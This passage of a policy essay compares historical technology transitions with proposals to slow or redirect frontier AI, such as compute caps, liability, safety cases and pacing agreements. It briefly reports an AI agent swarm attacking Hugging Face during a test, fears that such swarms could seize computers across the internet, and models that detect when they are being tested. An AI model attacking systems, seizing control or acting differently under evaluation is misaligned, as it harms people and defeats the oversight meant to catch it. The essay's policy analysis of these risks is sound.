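Existing code still slows the switch. Companies depend on billions of lines of C and C++, and new code has to work with them. Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, began accepting Rust in 2022. Some of its maintainers objected to looking after code in two languages. A leader of the Rust for Linux project quit in 2024 over what he called "nontechnical nonsense". In December 2025 the maintainers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment. American security agencies have urged software makers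 to plan a move to safer languages, but their advice isn't binding.

AI may make it much cheaper to convert old code. In 2026 the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used AI to port it from Zig, which leaves most memory management to the programmer, to Rust. Bun was a favourable case, because its owner, Anthropic, sells AI for writing software, and its developers had many automated tests to catch mistakes. A hospital or factory may have old software with no tests and nobody left who understands it. A hurried conversion can also keep the original design and turn off many of Rust's checks.

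AI also makes it easier to find and repair errors in C and C++, which reduces the benefit of switching to another language. Bun is therefore good evidence that switching can become easier, but not that most owners of old software will do it.

### What the four cases have in common

| | CFCs | Solar power | British coal | Memory-safe languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a usable substitute at the start? | For some uses | Yes, but very expensive | Yes, mainly gas | Only where speed mattered less |
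| Could incumbents profit from it? | Yes, the largest ones | Some, but newcomers led | Yes, most owned other plants | Yes |
| Was there a binding deadline? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Were there few producers? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Did anyone compensate the losers? | Developing countries received aid | Rarely | Little, though converted plants received subsidies | No |

In all four cases, a usable substitute eventually became available. CFC makers had to finish developing theirs, solar panels had to become cheaper, and programmers needed a safe language that was fast enough. Someone could also make money from each change, although in solar power that was often a new company. Compensating incumbents was rarely important, perhaps because most of them had something else to sell.

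The two transitions that are complete or nearly complete had binding deadlines and few producers, while the two unfinished ones had neither. Governments find it easier to set a deadline when a substitute is ready and only a few companies have to agree, so the deadlines may partly reflect progress already made rather than explain it. The unfinished transitions are also much larger, since they involve the world's energy and most of its software.

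None of the four cases fully meets the sceptic's challenge. The CFC substitutes were more expensive but chemically similar, and solar power and Rust worked differently but spread widely only after their main disadvantages had shrunk. The sceptic is therefore right that societies rarely replace a harmful technology with something different that remains worse for its users. But whether a technology is competitive depends partly on policy. The Montreal Protocol created a market for expensive coolants by restricting the cheap ones, and subsidies supported solar power until it could compete.

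Four successes can't prove that any of these conditions is necessary or sufficient. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. Choosing only successes also leaves out transitions that had the same advantages and failed. In the 1960s, nuclear power had a working design, a few strong suppliers and utilities eager to buy, yet American orders collapsed in the 1970s. A fairer test would be to list harmful technologies that had a usable substitute at a given date, then check how many were still in use 30 years later.

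## What the cases suggest for redirecting AI

In the second half of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both said that AI development may need to slow down. DuPont took a similar position on CFCs in 1986, and governments signed a treaty within a year. But DuPont already had replacement chemicals in its laboratory that it expected to sell. The AI companies want time to make their current technology safer, and nobody has built a different design at full scale. Proposals for redirecting AI therefore must work without an agreed substitute, or help to create one.

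### Paying for a safer design

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, speeding up technologies that reduce danger and holding back those that create it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of delaying advanced AI and synthetic biology while investing in AI safety and biosecurity, but warns that countries may find it hard to coordinate the delay. A government can, however, fund safety and biosecurity research without other countries' agreement.

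Canada and Germany have started to do this. In September 2026 they promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which is developing Scientist AI. Canada is putting in C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing centre in Canada.

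The promise is worth about seven times LawZero's initial funding and should be enough to test a medium-sized version of the design. It is still small by industry standards. Anthropic spent about forty times as much on computing in the first half of 2026 ($8.9 billion, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*, 2026).

Governments supported solar power with guaranteed prices as well as research grants. Scientist AI has no such guarantee yet. A government could promise to buy a Scientist AI guardrail for the AI agents its own departments use if it passed published tests. If it failed, the government would spend almost nothing. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes Scientist AI mainly as a monitor for other AI systems, so a guardrail is probably the first version LawZero could sell.

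### Limiting the computation

Governments can track AI chips more easily than ideas, because few companies make the best chips and the data centers that house them use a lot of power. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose leaders expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty to limit AI training. It would ban training runs that use more than a trillion trillion operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-4.

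A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as methods improve. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run at the limit can achieve what once took eight times as much computation. To remain as strict, the limit would have to keep falling or be based on something other than computation.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could help coordinate a slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. A limit on perplexity would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from extra chips. But it would miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, because that training can make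 a model a better agent without improving its predictions of text.

The most common objection to any American limit on AI is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would also have less to copy.

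A company that gives up some computation may lose less of its lead than it seems. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation improves AI by one step, and an American company has ten times as much computation as its Chinese rival, so it is one step ahead. If it gives up half its computation, it still has five times as much as its rival and is 0.7 of a step ahead.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead. That is plausible for moderate limits, but a limit as strict as the draft treaty's would give the lead to any country that ignored it. A strict limit would also have to come soon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a coordinated pause becomes harder as powerful models spread and more groups can do frontier research.

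### Making developers pay for harm

A carbon price makes a coal plant's owner pay for pollution as it happens, while liability law makes a company pay after it has hurt someone. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has also written about climate policy, proposed in 2024 that AI developers should pay for serious harm even if they were careful, and that the law should require them to carry insurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep the existing rule, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. He also says that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

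Both versions work poorly for the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can pay at most $1 trillion, so its expected payout is only $1 billion.

Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the larger danger. Suppose the same conduct also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident. To make up the missing $4 billion, a court would have to award $40 billion in punitive damages for that accident. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which here would be $100 million. Courts could therefore follow Weil's proposal only if legislators or judges changed the law.

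Nuclear power had the same problem. Private insurers wouldn't cover a major reactor accident, so in 1957 the US Congress capped operators' liability. Today each American site carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators pay into a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion and gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety.

A shared fund might suit AI because only a handful of companies train the leading models. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has caused few large ones so far. A cap would also leave victims to bear the worst losses, which are the main reason for worrying about AI.

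### Requiring evidence of safety first

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. A similar rule for AI would move the burden of proof to developers.

Amodei proposed much of this on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains the details. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, start using it internally and release it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test it, and the authorities could block training or release if the safeguards didn't match the model's abilities. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as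 employees. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, supports most of Amodei's list but doubts it would have much effect, since a company could satisfy the rules with a risk report that reveals little. He also says that evaluators already working inside the companies do not have the full access that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

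Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had found serious weaknesses and didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. Someone needs the power to act on what evaluators find, so the proposed authority to block a model matters more than the evaluators' access.

Someone must also be able to judge the evidence. Oil inspectors know how fires start on a platform, but nobody has an agreed way to show that a powerful model has no dangerous goals, especially if it can detect when it is being tested. A regulator who insisted on strong proof might have to stop frontier development, while one who accepted the usual tests would approve nearly everything.

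The strict version could do for AI what the Montreal Protocol did for CFC substitutes. If regulators refused to approve models without a convincing safety argument, a design that came with one would be valuable even if it cost more to run. This would work only if the rules specified the required result without assuming that every system works like today's models.

### Slowing everyone at once

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the speed of automated AI research, but they did not ask for a pause. Like the British match makers, they argued that a company that acts alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as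 writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want to be able to slow down, but weaker evidence that they would agree on when to do it.

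By September, Amodei already wanted to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was speeding up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take control of computers across the whole internet. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then agreeing limits between companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

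His November essay also proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose each new model could build its successor in 30 days. Without a wait, a company would produce about twelve generations a year. With a 14-day wait it would produce about eight, and with a 90-day wait about three. If each generation took six months, the 90-day wait would reduce the number produced in three years from six to four. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is improving fastest. Developers could still use older models during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

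Slowing together might also save the companies money, because each could train less without falling behind. By Világgazdaság's figures, only 27 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing in early 2026 went on use that brings in revenue, and the rest went on training, research and free users. But customers often lose when competitors agree to hold back, which is why competition law restricts such agreements. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

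China is harder to include. Amodei wants to cooperate with it on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade only with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, but American chip controls apply to China whether or not it slows down. The controls may keep China behind, but they give it no reason to join an agreement unless the United States offers to relax them.

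Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and Mynavi News reports that it is moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and related work. But it also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. A six-week delay is easier for a leading company than for one that is behind, so this is weak evidence about whether the industry would accept a longer one.

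### Leaving the companies

Bengio doesn't expect regulation to arrive in time. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), he asks researchers to consider whether they want to be part of a dangerous race. He accepts that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with preparing the next model for release. He also wants some of those who leave to help build safer systems at LawZero and similar organisations.

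Scientists have sometimes held back a technology by declining to work on it. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, published case studies of valuable technologies that people had hesitated to use: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering (altering the climate on purpose). The group concluded that social norms can be powerful, and that a few scientists can have a lot of influence while a field is young. Many climate scientists avoided geoengineering until the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen argued in 2006 for studying it.

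AI is now an established field with products to sell. A frontier company can usually replace a researcher who leaves, and the replacement may care less about safety. LawZero would probably gain more from fifty experienced researchers than the companies would lose, so Bengio's appeal makes more sense as a way to staff an alternative than to stop the race.

Employees can also influence a company without leaving it. At OpenAI, their objections led the company's president to drop a $25 million political donation. Amodei says that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices when job candidates cite those practices as their reason for choosing Anthropic. This influence depends on companies needing people, so it will shrink if AI takes over more of the research.

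### Where the comparison with energy fails

| How AI differs from energy | Effect on efforts to redirect it |
|---|---|
| It has no agreed safer substitute | Harder, because a government can't set a deadline for switching to something that may not work |
| It changes much faster | Easier, because companies soon replace their equipment; harder, because a law may be out of date when it takes effect |
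| Few companies lead it | Easier, because inspectors can visit all of them |
| Rival states want to lead it | Harder, because each fears that restraint will help the other |
| Most of the feared harm lies ahead | Harder, because there are few victims to demand action and little evidence to settle disputes |
| Some leading developers ask for limits | Easier, if they will also accept limits they didn't design |

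The features that make AI easier to redirect mostly help governments slow it down or supervise it. AI is still hard to replace because it has no substitute, and none of the other differences solves that problem. Coal, by contrast, had many owners, and many of them resisted change, but it had an obvious replacement once cleaner plants were available.

Britain took twelve years to close its coal plants, even with gas plants ready. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI keeps changing this quickly, a new law that gives a regulator power to respond to new systems will do more good than one that lists detailed rules for current ones.

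Requests for limits are also less unusual than they look, as DuPont and the match makers showed. AI companies have not asked for a rule that would end their main way of making money, as the CFC ban eventually did. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

### When slow change protects people

Inertia has mostly been a problem so far because it kept dangerous technologies in use, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also see a benefit in it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will take decades to transform most work, even if laboratories improve it quickly. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals, banks and courts will be at least as careful with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption gives society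 time to find problems and adapt, and they would rather make institutions more resilient than restrict who can build AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for harms that depend on wide use, such as a faulty system making medical decisions, but badly for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents did that damage during a test, before customers had adopted anything, so slow adoption couldn't have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was small, and that better computer security would help against human attackers too.

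In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) also questions whether AI will advance without resistance, and criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI while doing little to stop it. Past technologies provoked organised opposition, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who struck in 2023, partly over AI. He expects different countries to take different paths. He lists path dependence and lock-in among the social processes that these scenarios neglect, which supports much of the reasoning about lock-in.

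Resistance slows a technology but doesn't always make people safer. Public opposition helped stop nuclear plants, and many countries burned more coal as a result. The effect of a delay depends on what people use instead and what they do with the extra time.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* offers a way to think about how long to delay AI. Some dangers come from a single step, such as creating the first superintelligent AI. Others build up every year, such as the chance that someone creates a different dangerous technology. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Suppose also that each year of waiting adds 0.3 percentage points of risk from other dangers. The first year of delay then removes 1 percentage point of risk and adds 0.3. The thirteenth year removes less than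 it adds, so the best delay is twelve years.

These numbers are invented and leave out people who would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. But they show that the case for waiting depends on research making progress. If research removed none of the risk, delay would only add danger. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

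In 2023 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled a powerful technology whose dangers people learn about over time, and found that society should adopt it gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Their model supports caution in using AI, but it gives no reason to delay replacing a design that is already doing harm.

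### Advice from climate policy

An article in Resources, the magazine of the American think tank Resources for the Future, draws several lessons for AI from energy and climate policy. The first comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that even a small chance of a climate catastrophe can justify strong action. The article applies this to AI and recommends that Congress set clear safety rules now, because the worst AI risks might arrive within years.

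The climate economist William Nordhaus disagreed with Weitzman, replying that his argument holds only under special assumptions and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works for climate change. The same dispute arises for AI. A small chance of disaster can justify slowing AI down, but someone could also argue for speeding it up because AI might prevent a different disaster. It helps to know which disaster is more likely and how much a policy would change that likelihood.

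Resources also recommends planning for workers who lose their jobs, sharing the benefits of data centres with nearby towns, and investing some of the tax on AI profits in a permanent public fund, as Norway does with oil money. These policies would make AI fairer and might prevent a backlash against AI as a whole.

But they could also make AI harder to restrict. According to the article, coal, oil and gas keep local support because they provide well-paid jobs, royalties and money for schools. A town whose school budget depended on a data centre would have a similar reason to oppose limits on computation. If a public fund held shares in AI companies, every citizen would lose a little money when the government slowed those companies down.

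Mildenberger's work on climate politics suggests that governments should be careful about giving an industry such allies before setting its rules. A government could avoid much of the problem by paying towns for the land and power a data centre uses, whichever AI system runs there, and by investing the public fund across the whole economy.
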